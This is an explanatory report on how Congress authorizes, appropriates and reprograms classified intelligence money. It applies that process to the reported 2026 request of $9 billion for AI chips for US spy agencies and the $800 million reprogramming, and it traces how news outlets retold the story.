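# Congress and the money for US intelligence agencies' AI chips: the $9 billion request and the $800 million reprogramming of 2026

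## How Congress approves secret intelligence spending

By late May 2026 the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the US intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Current and former officials described the request to the New York Times, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. The administration was also "reprogramming" another $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. Both sums were for compute, meaning the chips that run AI models and the data centers, power and cooling that support them.

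The $9 billion was proposed new money, while the $800 million was money that Congress had already provided for something else and that officials were now redirecting. Strictly, reprogramming means using money for a different purpose within the same appropriation account, while a transfer moves money between accounts and requires statutory authority. News reports often call both reprogramming, so it is unclear from the published account which one the administration meant.

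### What White House approval means

An agency generally cannot ask Congress for more money directly. Under 31 U.S.C. 1108(e), its officials may submit a funding request to Congress, or ask for an increase in one, only when the House or the Senate invites them to. Otherwise the request goes through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that clears agencies' funding requests and sends them to Congress. *Section 22—Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), part of OMB's budget manual, Circular A-11, requires agencies to send OMB their budget justifications, testimony and letters to committees for clearance, normally at least five working days before Congress sees them. The same rule covers reprogramming requests, so the $800 million request would ordinarily have gone to OMB as well.

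"The White House has approved" therefore most likely means that OMB had cleared the $9 billion request to go to Congress in the President's name. This is an inference from the usual procedure, since the officials quoted by the Times mentioned only the White House. The account also does not make clear whether the request had gone to Congress by then. OMB treats the President's budget decisions as confidential until he transmits them, so an approved request can exist for some time without any public document.

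This kind of approval does not give an agency any money to spend. For that, the agency needs budget authority, the legal permission to commit the government to pay, and only Congress can grant it.

### From request to contract

Intelligence spending is divided into two programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The National Intelligence Program (NIP), managed by the Director of National Intelligence, pays for all of the CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) is the Defense Department's own budget for intelligence that supports military operations. An activity belongs mainly to the NIP if it supports more than one department or provides a service that several agencies share, such as secure communications. A classified computing cloud used by both the CIA and the NSA seems to qualify too.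 But the Pentagon may also spend MIP money to add capacity to NIP systems, so the $9 billion could in principle come from both programs.

In an ordinary year, each program's managers prepare their budget requests under joint guidance from the Director of National Intelligence and the under secretary of defense who runs the MIP. For the NIP, the intelligence community's chief financial officer then produces classified Congressional Budget Justification Books, which explain each program to the two intelligence committees. If the chips were in the regular budget, the detailed case for them would be in those books. Other agencies must post their justifications online within two weeks of sending them to Congress, but OMB exempts classified justifications.

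Congress then acts twice, first through an authorization, a law that permits a program and sets a ceiling or terms for its funding, usually without providing the money. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence draft an Intelligence Authorization Act each year. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, told members at their session on the fiscal 2027 bill that the bill and its classified attachments cover the President's requests for both the NIP and the MIP. Congress often passes the act as part of a larger bill. The fiscal 2026 version was one division of the annual defense policy act.

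An appropriation is the law that provides the budget authority itself. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees are in charge of appropriations, and their defense subcommittees handle most of the intelligence work because most intelligence dollars are in the defense budget. Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending Trends* (2024) attributes that arrangement to security, since the defense budget hid those dollars. The draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), lists Ken Calvert of California, who chairs the House subcommittee, as the member reporting it. Very little in such a bill is labeled as intelligence. LegiList's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* identifies two open accounts in the Senate's fiscal 2026 bill, one for CIA pensions and one for the Intelligence Community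 Management Account, which belongs to the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Smaller parts of the National Intelligence Program belong to other departments, which further complicates approval. The 9/11 Commission proposed giving one committee the power to both authorize and appropriate intelligence funds. Others wanted to separate intelligence appropriations from the defense bill, or at least give them their own title within it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations* (2013) reports that even these milder proposals met opposition.

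Congress can appropriate money for most federal programs without first authorizing it, but the rule for intelligence is stricter. Under section 3094 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, an intelligence agency may commit or spend appropriated funds on an intelligence activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" them, which the law defines as both authorizing and appropriating the funds for that activity. There are exceptions for the CIA's contingency reserve, for payments from one agency to another, and for shifting money to a higher-priority activity after notifying the intelligence and appropriations committees.

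The defense appropriations act usually contains a sentence deeming its intelligence money authorized until that year's authorization act passes, so a late authorization bill does not by itself leave the agencies without funds.

The same section also bars an agency from using any available funds for an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. If Congress considered the chip purchase and turned it down, the agencies could not pay for it with other money, though lawyers could argue over how broadly to define the activity.

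The last legal step is obligation, a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract. Between the appropriation and the contract, officials apportion the money (release it for use, usually in stages) and allot it within the agency. For secret programs, even this bookkeeping is sensitive. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026, the two intelligence committees ordered a study of what it would take to carry out these steps on systems fit for classified information. Signing a contract would not immediately provide working chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that even immediate approval would be followed by a significant delay while Amazon Web Services and other providers built suitable data centers for the classified networks.

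### How Congress votes on sums the public cannot see

A classified annex is the secret document that accompanies an intelligence or defense bill and sets out funding by program. In the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Section 101 authorizes funds for the government's intelligence activities without giving an amount. Section 102 sets the amounts as those in a classified Schedule of Authorizations, and this reference gives the secret amounts the force of law. The committee states in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the schedule "has the legal status of public law".

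The schedule lists the amounts, and the rest of the annex explains them. For fiscal 2026, the two committees used the annex to describe the scope and intent of their decisions in detail. They authorized the agencies to spend what the President had requested, as modified by the schedule and subject to the procedures for reprogramming. The appropriators also have a classified annex, which the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-162*, on the fiscal 2026 defense bill, lists in its table of contents.

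The Senate committee's annex goes to the Appropriations Committees of both chambers and to the President, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. The President may distribute the relevant parts of the schedule within the executive branch. The bill bars him from publishing any of it, except for the NIP total that existing law requires to be disclosed, or as needed to carry out the budget or another law. A senator would have to read the annex to learn whether the bill paid for AI chips. The committees could grant, cut or refuse the $9 billion without changing the public bill.

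The government must publish little about intelligence spending. Under section 3306 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the President discloses the total requested for the NIP when he submits his annual budget. Within 30 days after the fiscal year ends, the Director of National Intelligence discloses the total Congress appropriated. The President can waive or postpone either disclosure by telling the intelligence committees that it would damage national security. No comparable statute covers the MIP, but the Defense Department publishes that total voluntarily.

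This limited disclosure requirement is a compromise. Until 2007 the government kept even the NIP total secret, apart from two announcements in the late 1990s. George Tenet, then the head of US intelligence, argued in 1999 that year-to-year changes in the total would show foreign governments how Congress rated American capabilities, helping them direct their efforts against US collection. The September 11 commission argued that a single total reveals little about sources and methods, and that the public can hardly judge priorities without it. But it agreed with the intelligence agencies that a breakdown of the total could do damage. Congress wrote roughly that position into law in 2007, and in 2010 it required disclosure of the amount requested as well.

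According to the Congressional Research Service, some members introduced bills in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019 to make the President publish a total for each agency. None of those bills changed the rule. In *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ruled out any further disclosure of classified NIP budget information.

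The timing of the rule matters for the $9 billion because the President's duty to disclose applies to the annual budget. As the section is worded, a request he sends later in the year requires no new disclosure. If Congress granted such a request within the NIP, the money would appear only as part of the appropriated total, after the fiscal year had ended.

### The bills that could carry the $9 billion

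The published account gives neither the request's fiscal year nor the bill that would fund it, which leaves four possibilities. The simplest is the regular defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026. If the chips were already in the budget that the President sent to Congress in the spring, the request was in the classified justification books and needed no further paperwork. Congress can also add money that nobody formally requested, and section 3094 allows agencies to spend it if Congress has both specifically authorized and appropriated it.

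If the White House decided on the purchase after sending Congress the budget, it could amend its request. OMB's *Section 110—Supplementals and Amendments* (2025), another part of Circular A-11, defines a budget amendment as a revision the President sends before the Appropriations Committees of both chambers have finished work on his request. Congress would still provide the money through the annual bill. Most amendments correct technical errors, and OMB notes that amendments for new policy are infrequent.

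A supplemental is an appropriation made during the fiscal year, on top of the regular annual ones. It would be the natural choice if the agencies needed the money before October. OMB discourages such requests and considers them only for unforeseen emergencies, workloads that an agency cannot control without a change in the law, payments that existing law requires within the year, new legislation that needs funds, and legal liabilities that the government should settle quickly. A chip shortage fits none of these neatly. The best argument would probably be that nobody foresaw it, and the Times did report that new AI models use more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier.

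The agency must identify which circumstance applies, give the date by which it needs to obligate the funds, account for its recent obligations, and propose cuts elsewhere in its own budget to offset the increase. OMB and the White House generally take at least three weeks to consider a request. If they agree, OMB's director typically sends it in a formal letter to the Speaker of the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026).

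Congress can choose which bill funds a request, regardless of how the President submits it. It can include a supplemental request in the next annual appropriations act or pass it separately. It can also use reconciliation, a budget procedure that takes the request out of the appropriators' control and lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by simple majority. This is useful when a bill lacks the votes to end debate under the Senate's normal rules.

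In 2025 Congress used reconciliation to add defense money to a year it had already funded. The Armed Services Committees, not the Appropriations Committees, wrote the defense provisions, on instructions that came through the Budget Committees. The Congressional Research Service observes that the administration arguably treated its request as an amendment to the next year's budget, while Congress handled it more like a supplemental for the current one. Using reconciliation for the $9 billion would take the drafting away from the defense subcommittees that normally fund intelligence. Section 3094 would still apply, so the bill would have to authorize the chip purchase as well as fund it, unless another law authorized it.

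## What officials disclosed about the $9 billion and the $800 million

A single New York Times report made both sums public on May 22, 2026. The reporters relied on unnamed current and former US officials, and did not quote a budget document or mention having seen one. They attributed some statements to these officials but gave no source for others, including the one about the $800 million.

### The request and the shortage behind it

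The Times attributed the White House's approval of the $9 billion directly to the officials, which gives that figure the clearest sourcing. Part of the money was for infrastructure that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a chip that needs liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. The Times did not report how much would go to chips and how much to buildings, power and cooling.

The published account also leaves unclear who would own the equipment. The agencies run most of their classified AI models on Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud networks, and the Times expected AWS and other providers to build the new data centers. The government might buy the chips and have the companies house them, or pay to use chips the companies own.

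The officials said people in the White House and Congress feared that a chip shortage was causing the agencies to fall behind in testing and deploying AI for top-secret work. AI tools help the agencies sort through large amounts of intelligence and are particularly useful for finding intercepted communications that analysts have overlooked. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the shortage had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required Nvidia's new chip. The NSA kept using an Anthropic model that could run on older chips.

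The agencies could also have done some of the work on their unclassified networks, which use the public internet and ordinary commercial data centers. Former intelligence officials warned that this might expose classified information.

One former official, Vinh Nguyen, spoke on the record. Nguyen, who had been the NSA's chief data scientist and was now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said that the agencies needed the best chips and models "on a timeline that matches the threat". His statement supports the general case for buying more compute, but the Times did not quote him on the request or on either sum.

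The word "shortage" covers two different problems. AI companies worldwide wanted more top-tier chips than manufacturers could supply. In addition, according to the Times, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money in past years to build facilities suited to the newest chips. Without such facilities, an agency could not make full use of Grace Blackwell chips even if Nvidia delivered them immediately.

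The difference could matter to the lawmakers who decide on the money, because the agencies did not control worldwide demand but were at least partly responsible for their past budgets. A skeptical appropriator could ask why the agencies had not planned better, and they could answer that few experts had foreseen the demand. The Times did not name a source for its statement about past budgets or report whether OMB or Congress had turned down the agencies' requests for more money in those years.

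### Why money alone would not bring quick results

The Times expected a delay even with immediate approval because classified cloud services take a long time to expand. They run in data centers that are physically separate from unclassified ones and have stricter security, on networks designed never to connect to the public internet. A company therefore cannot quickly convert a commercial data center to classified work, even if it has ample spare capacity.

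In 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion effort to upgrade its cloud services for the government. Some of that capacity might eventually serve the intelligence agencies, but the Times did not report how much of it would be classified or when it would open, and did not estimate the length of the delay. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, and Blackwell came out in 2025. If construction took more than about a year, the agencies might be moving into data centers designed for chips that were no longer the newest.

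The NSA would also need a separate agreement to use ChatGPT, even once it had the chips, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

The delay also makes the $800 million harder to interpret. The administration wanted that money to provide computing capacity sooner, but it cannot do much to speed up a purchase if the agencies lack suitable buildings. Officials may have planned to rent space in existing classified data centers, buy equipment that those centers could already support, or pay builders to start early, but the Times did not mention any of these plans.

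### A single sentence on the $800 million

The Times mentioned the $800 million in only half a sentence. After noting that Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, it reported that the administration "is also reprogramming $800 million for a more rapid acquisition of computing capacity". Anyone can check the need for congressional approval against the law, but there is no comparable way to check the reprogramming claim. That claim probably came from the same officials, but the Times did not attribute it to them.

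The wording suggests that the shift was under way but not necessarily complete. Officials might have been preparing a request to the committees, waiting for a reply, or already moving the money. The sentence does not identify the agencies that would receive the computing capacity, although the rest of the article implies the intelligence agencies. It is also unclear whether the $800 million would pay for some of the purchases in the $9 billion request, in which case Congress might later reduce the larger sum, or for additional ones.

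The Times did not name the programs that lost the money, so outsiders cannot tell what the agencies gave up. It also did not report whether the administration had notified the intelligence and appropriations committees.

The Times did not give a fiscal year or name a bill for the $9 billion, so it is hard to know which vote in Congress to watch. The newspaper also did not report whether the sum covered one year or several. If it covered several, comparing it with a single year's intelligence budget would exaggerate its size. The report gave no breakdown by agency, which would have helped show whether the money belonged in the National Intelligence Program, the Military Intelligence Program or both.

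The account gives just as little detail about Congress. Its evidence that lawmakers were worried about the shortage is what unnamed officials said, and it neither names nor quotes any of those lawmakers. The officials may well have been right, since agencies brief the intelligence committees regularly, but their statements do not show how many members were worried, whether they belonged to both parties, or whether any of them supported spending $9 billion.

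### The White House response

The White House declined to discuss the chip shortfall or its efforts to address it. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, objected to leaks of national security deliberations and to what he called "selectively sourced, unverified claims". He said the United States led the world in technology and was well prepared for any issues that might arise.

Cheung did not dispute either figure or deny that the White House had approved a request. This is weak evidence that the Times's account was accurate, because the request was secret and he might have been unable to correct a wrong number. His complaint about leaks suggests that the Times had learned of real deliberations, but a spokesman might make the same complaint about a garbled account of them.

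The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the NSA declined to comment. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic also declined, because the work was classified. Nvidia did not respond.

### How other outlets changed the story

Many outlets repeated the Times story within days. None of the retellings discussed here cited the outlet's own officials or reported a fact about the money that the Times did not have, as an outlet with its own source normally would. The number of retellings could therefore be mistaken for confirmation by several newsrooms. The retellings also introduced several errors.

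The White House had approved only a request for the $9 billion, but OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret "funding package" that the US government had approved. It is an AI-generated summary on a site run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The site carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the organization's official views.

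Hoodline's *D.C. Power Play* (2026), an AI-assisted article of May 29, says the administration approved the request on May 22. It cites a Philadelphia Inquirer article that gives no approval date, so Hoodline probably mistook the publication date for the approval date. The Hoodline article is also inconsistent about the $800 million, saying in one passage that officials are still reprogramming it and in another that the White House has already done so.

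Hoodline calculated that $9 billion could buy 225,000 to 300,000 Nvidia H100-class cards at $30,000 to $40,000 each, before the cost of servers and buildings. The arithmetic is correct, but the H100 is an older chip that the Times did not mention. Hoodline also pointed out that Grace Blackwell systems cost much more and need more infrastructure. The calculation therefore does not indicate how many chips the agencies had requested.

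Several outlets added the word "emergency", which does not appear in the Times account as the Inquirer printed it. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* calls the $9 billion an emergency funding request. TelecomLive's *How US government's chip shortage problem may be 'good news for' Anthropic* does too, and attributes the description to the Times. Both articles describe the money as helping "America's premier spy agencies" to secure "high-end semiconductors", so either one borrowed from the other or both drew on the same earlier text.

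A reader who took the word literally in a budgeting context might conclude that the White House had decided to ask for a supplemental, but the Times did not report that.

Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets*, from the English-language site of an Israeli news organization, instead applies "emergency" to the smaller sum, saying the administration had begun releasing about $800 million in "emergency funding from other budgets". El Balad's *لا دبابات ولا طائرات*, an Arabic article that credits Ynet's parent newspaper, Yedioth Ahronoth, says the money came from emergency budgets. By this second retelling, "reprogramming", an ordinary term for redirecting money, had become a claim about a special fund.

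The source of the $800 million is also unclear. The Next Web reported that the White House was taking it from "other government budgets", and some trade coverage went further and said it came from other agencies. Reprogramming does take money from existing programs, but these could have been the CIA's or the NSA's own lower-priority programs. The Times did not report that any other agency had lost funds.

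Some retellings also changed the purpose of the request. Ynetnews said most of the money was for building infrastructure, and The Next Web said it would pay for specialized federal data centers. The Times reported only that the request was partly for infrastructure, and it expected private companies to build the data centers. Ynetnews and The Next Web also presented competition with China as a reason for the purchase. The Times mentioned China only to note that the United States barred exports of Blackwell chips there, though officials may well have had China in mind.

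Cybersecitalia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*, an Italian article that credits the Times, correctly reported that Congress still had to authorize the $9 billion and that the administration was reallocating $800 million. But its opening paragraph states that the government will invest the $9 billion, as if Congress had already agreed.

### Did The Information report it separately?

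Only Ynetnews points to a second original report. It attributes the story to officials who spoke to both the Times and The Information, a technology news site. If that were correct, two newsrooms would have obtained the $9 billion figure, which would make it considerably more reliable.

The evidence for this is weak. Ynetnews does not quote The Information or attribute any specific detail to it. Its figures and its account of the purchase match the Times, except for the changes described above. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which covers the same shortage of Grace Blackwell chips, credits only the Times.

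*White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*, by Schwartz and Palazzolo in The Information, reported on a planned executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review AI models. The Times also discussed that order in its article, because President Trump had canceled the signing ceremony the day before. Ynetnews may have combined the two stories, though this is a guess. The Information could also have published a separate report on the chips for its subscribers. Counting the Times as the only original source is safer until such a report turns up.

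### What anonymous officials can establish

Officials who disclose classified information can lose their jobs or face prosecution, so reporters often have to rely on anonymous sources for stories about secret budgets. More than one official spoke to the Times, which reported specifically that the White House had approved a request for $9 billion. A current official could have known this directly, but a former official might have heard it secondhand, and the Times did not indicate who supplied which detail. Still, it is reasonable to believe that the White House had approved a request of roughly that size by May 22. The $800 million is less certain, because the Times gave it little space and no attribution.

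The officials' account of the shortage calls for more caution than the $9 billion figure. People who want Congress to fund a purchase have a reason to tell reporters how badly the agencies need it, especially before lawmakers decide. The Times did not report its sources' motives, and they may not have had this one. But whether the agencies were "falling behind" is partly a matter of judgment, and the article does not say how many chips were missing or name any operation that suffered. Its most specific evidence is the trouble with running the newest versions of ChatGPT.

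Anonymous officials are also unreliable on legal details. Someone who knows that the White House approved $9 billion may not know which account would receive it, or may use "reprogramming" loosely. A notice to the committees, a formal budget amendment or the text of a bill would be better evidence. Even an accurate account from May 22 could not show whether Congress later provided the $9 billion or whether the $800 million led to a signed contract.

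## The legal rules for reprogramming intelligence money

Congress had already appropriated the $800 million for other purposes, so no new appropriation was needed. Officials needed legal authority to spend the money on computing capacity instead, and they had to notify certain committees. They could redirect money within a single appropriation account. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) could also move money among the parts of the National Intelligence Program (NIP), and the Secretary of Defense could transfer it between Pentagon accounts. Moving $800 million might have required more than one of these methods.

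Most of the detailed limits are in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2026. The act became law on February 3, 2026, as part of Public Law 119-75, according to Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* puts the defense total at $839.2 billion, so the $800 million reprogramming is less than 0.1 percent of it. However officials moved the money, they also had to satisfy section 504 of the National Security Act, which covers all appropriated money that agencies spend on intelligence.

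### Section 504

Under section 504 (section 3094 of Title 50), Congress must have "specifically authorized" intelligence money, and this applies to amounts as well as activities. If Congress had authorized and appropriated $200 million for a classified computing program, the agencies could spend that amount without further steps. To spend another $800 million on it, they would have to take money that Congress had authorized for something else.

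Section 504 of the National Security Act allows intelligence money to be moved to a higher-priority activity only if the change also supports an "emergent need", makes a program more effective or increases efficiency. The DNI, the Secretary of Defense or the Attorney General, depending on the money involved, must first notify the intelligence and appropriations committees. The section does not set a waiting period or let the committees block the change.

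A purchase of AI chips would probably meet these conditions easily, because officials could argue that more computing capacity would make the agencies' work more effective. Before 2010 the test of need was stricter, because the need had to arise from unforeseen requirements. Congress still applies that older test to transfers between accounts, through the annual appropriations act. For such a transfer, officials would have to explain why a shortage that came partly from the agencies' own past budgets was unforeseen.

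The fiscal 2026 act may have made section 504 easier to satisfy. Section 8073 of the act is the usual sentence deeming intelligence money authorized, but this version also covers money made available "by the transfer of funds in this Act". Read broadly, the clause would authorize any money that officials lawfully transferred to AI computing, so the conditions for redirected money would not apply. It could also be read more narrowly, to cover only transfers that Congress itself wrote into the act. The difference is probably small in practice, because the act has its own notice rules.

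Section 504 bans paying for activities that Congress has refused to fund. The ban presumably did not apply while the $9 billion request was pending. If Congress had refused the request before the agencies committed the $800 million, lawyers would have had to decide whether both sums were for the same activity.

### Redirecting money within an account

A single appropriation account can pay for many programs, both secret and public. In general, an agency may shift money among them without a specific law allowing it, because Congress appropriated the money to the account as a whole. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), when it let the Indian Health Service end a children's program funded from a lump sum. Congress can restrict this freedom by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* notes that Congress may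 limit how much an agency can reprogram and that agencies must often notify the Appropriations Committees before or shortly after a change.

Congress considerably restricted reprogramming in the fiscal 2026 act. Section 8006 gives the funding tables in the classified annex the same legal force as the act's text. It does the same for the public tables that list Congress's changes to particular projects. If the annex tables set an amount for a secret satellite program, for example, that amount would be legally binding.

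Under section 8074, officials may not use reprogrammed money to start a new program unless national security requires them to begin it immediately and they have notified the defense committees in writing. Renting more capacity on an existing classified cloud might not count as a new program, but building a data center might.

Section 8084 contains the most important notice rule for NIP money. Officials must give 30 days' notice if a change would do any of the following:

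- start a new effort
- end a program with $10 million or more in funding
- move money into or out of the NIP
- move money between appropriations
- raise or lower the cumulative funding levels in the classified annex.

An $800 million shift of NIP money to computing would almost certainly meet at least one of these descriptions, even if every dollar stayed in its original account. The notice goes to the two intelligence committees and to the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees. Officials may shorten the 30-day notice period for urgent national security needs. If they had given notice on May 22, the day the Times published its report, the full period would have ended on June 21.

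By early April, the DNI also had to send the committees a baseline report showing how much Congress had provided for each part of the NIP. Until the committees received it, officials could not reprogram or transfer the act's NIP money unless the DNI certified an emergency in writing. The Pentagon must submit a similar report for its own money, and did so on March 4 with its *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026).

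Reprogramming within an account may also draw on money from earlier years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion in unexpired, uncommitted funds from earlier laws. Much of that money surely had a planned use, but $800 million is only about 0.2 percent of the total.

### The DNI's power to move money

Much of the NIP's money is in Pentagon accounts, but the Pentagon cannot redirect it on its own. Under section 102A(d) of the National Security Act (50 U.S.C. 3024(d)), no one may transfer or reprogram NIP funds without the DNI's prior approval, except under procedures the DNI has set. When Congress created the position in 2004, it gave the DNI more authority over this budget than the previous head of US intelligence had, according to the Congressional Research Service. By law, the departments' budget officers must carry out these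 changes quickly. If one of them defies the law or the DNI's direction, the DNI must report it to the President and Congress within 15 days of finding out.

The DNI may move money from one NIP program to another. Since 2010 the DNI has also been able to send it to other departments for "systems of common concern" that help collect, process or analyze intelligence, or to programs outside the NIP to fill critical gaps in sharing or access. A classified computing network that several agencies use seems to be a system of common concern. OMB's director must approve every transfer, and the DNI must consult the heads of the affected departments and, if CIA money is involved, the CIA director.

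The tests of priority and need are the same as in section 504. The DNI may not use this power to end an acquisition program or to add to the contingency reserves of the DNI or the CIA. The total the DNI takes from any one department or agency in a fiscal year must be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of the NIP money available to that department or agency.

The DNI may exceed the ceilings, or end an acquisition program, if the head of the affected department agrees. If the money comes from the CIA, the CIA director must agree. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the Secretary of Defense decides for it, and the NSA's director has no formal say. The secretary and the CIA director may delegate this decision only to their deputies.

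Congress has kept the ceiling at $150 million since 2004, despite inflation. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* show that it last changed this subsection in 2010, when it left the figure as it was. Its December 2025 amendments changed other parts of the section.

The subsection leaves it to the appropriations acts to set how much the DNI may move each year. Section 8089 of the fiscal 2026 act lets the DNI transfer up to $1.5 billion of that act's NIP money, with OMB's approval. The new use must have a higher priority than the old one and meet "unforeseen intelligence requirements", and Congress must not have denied funds for it. Moving the whole $800 million between accounts this way would have used more than half of the year's limit.

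Only transfers between accounts seem to count against the DNI's $1.5 billion allowance. In the Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action*, the public cover sheet for a secret fiscal 2026 change, the Pentagon proposed moving $111.5 million to a classified Air Force research program but counted only $105.5 million against the allowance. The $6 million difference matches a sum that came from the same Air Force research account and so did not move between accounts.

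### How many agencies would have to contribute

If the DNI wanted to collect the $800 million from NIP agencies and none of the officials who could lift the ceilings had agreed to do so, the DNI would need money from at least six agencies. Each would have to give less than $150 million, so five would supply less than $750 million.

Under the 5 percent ceiling, the contributing agencies together would need to have more than $16 billion in NIP money that year, however the DNI divided the $800 million among them. If six agencies gave equal shares, each would contribute about $133 million and would need more than $2.67 billion in NIP money. If eight did, each would contribute $100 million and would need more than $2 billion.

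The DNI could not use a very small agency as the sixth contributor. Even if each of the other five gave almost $150 million, the sixth would have to give more than $50 million, so it would need more than $1 billion in NIP money. Earlier changes in the same fiscal year also count, so an agency that had already given up $100 million could lose less than $50 million more.

This calculation treats the NSA and the Defense Department's other intelligence agencies as separate contributors. That is open to some dispute, because the ceilings apply to each "department or agency, as appropriate". If the Defense Department counted as a single contributor, its agencies would be limited to a combined total of less than $150 million, and the DNI would struggle to find the rest elsewhere without someone's consent.

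But the DNI would need fewer agencies if department heads consented. If the Secretary of Defense agreed to take $400 million from the NSA, the DNI would need only three more contributors for the other $400 million. The secretary could also agree to take the entire sum from the Defense Department's agencies. The White House supported buying more computing capacity, so a cabinet member would have had little reason to refuse unless the cuts hurt a program that the department valued. The six-agency minimum therefore applies only if the DNI acted without consent, and fewer agencies may have contributed.

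### The Pentagon's transfer authority

Section 8005 of the fiscal 2026 act lets the Secretary of Defense transfer up to $6 billion between Pentagon accounts, with OMB's approval. The conditions resemble those for the DNI. The money must go to higher-priority items that meet "unforeseen military requirements", and Congress must not have denied funds for them. A transfer of $800 million would use about 13 percent of that limit.

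This is the natural authority for moving MIP money, because the secretary only has to consult the DNI first. For NIP money in Pentagon accounts, the secretary would still need the DNI's approval. The Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026 had a stricter rule. According to *Senate Report 119-51*, the bill barred officials from moving the NIP money it authorized except as section 102A(d) allows.

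Section 8005 requires the secretary to notify Congress "promptly" of each transfer, which could mean after the transfer. For intelligence activities, however, section 504 requires notice before an agency spends redirected money.

Under section 8006, the secretary may not use section 8005 to transfer procurement or research amounts specified in the binding tables, except for their "proper execution". This restriction mentions only section 8005, so it does not appear to cover the DNI's transfers under section 8089. Section 8005 also excludes military construction, so the secretary could use it more easily for chips or rented capacity than for a data center paid for with construction funds.

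A joint purchase by the CIA and the NSA could trigger another notice. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense* requires officials to notify the Appropriations Committees before moving money between the CIA and the Pentagon for an activity other than the one they justified to Congress. The agencies could not avoid such complications by creating a dedicated NIP account for AI, because section 8064 prohibits new NIP accounts. But the U.S. Code's *Appropriations for Defense intelligence elements* allows the Pentagon's intelligence agencies to hold accounts that receive transfers from both the secretary of defense and the DNI.

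The choice of account also determines how long the agencies have to sign contracts, because transferred money takes on the expiration date of the account that receives it. The main Pentagon accounts for fiscal 2026 operations expire on September 30, 2026, while research accounts generally last until September 2027 and procurement accounts until September 2028. If the agencies planned to rent cloud capacity with operations money, they had about four months left when the Times published its report. With procurement money, they had more than two years, which would help considerably if they had to wait for suitable buildings.

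The act's purchasing rules would still apply to money from the act. Under section 8035, the agencies may not use that money to buy a foreign-made supercomputer unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that national security requires the purchase and that no American manufacturer can supply the capability. Section 8010 bars the Pentagon from starting a multiyear procurement contract worth more than $500 million unless the act specifically provides for it. To spend the full $800 million through one such contract, officials would have needed a provision naming it, and the section lists only missile programs.

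### Notice and approval

These laws all require officials to tell committees about certain changes, but none requires the committees to agree. In practice, the committees expect the Pentagon to ask permission for larger or more sensitive changes. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, sets a $15 million threshold and calls for prior approval. Congress used section 8006 to write the amounts in the act's tables into law, but left the approval rule in the statement.

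The Pentagon usually complies. In 2025 the Department of Defense asked to move $181.7 million in a package affecting the MIP and described the request as "submitted for approval". It listed possible reasons for asking, including the use of transfer authority, amounts above the committees' thresholds, programs of special interest to Congress and new programs. The department's *Reprogramming Action*, a fiscal 2026 request about reserve personnel, uses the same wording.

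The Pentagon asked Congress to let it shift $4.3 billion, mainly toward personnel costs (Breaking Defense, 2026). It sent the 47-page request on June 29, 2026, the last day section 8005 allowed for requests that combined several reprogrammings.

The approval rule rests on custom largely because of *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision. An immigration law had let either chamber of Congress overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a person to stay in the country. The House used that power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court struck the power down, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A committee cannot do this alone, so if a statute let the Appropriations Committees veto a reprogramming, the executive branch could treat the veto as unenforceable.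 A requirement to notify Congress and then wait doesn't have this problem, because it only gives Congress time to pass a law.

Congress still writes committee vetoes into statutes. Section 8069 of the fiscal 2026 act, on a possible change in the command of the Navy's Pacific forces, lets the Navy proceed 30 days after notifying the Appropriations Committees unless either committee objects. After *Chadha*, such an objection probably has no legal force. Sections 8005, 8084 and 8089, the provisions most likely to cover the $800 million, contain no committee veto.

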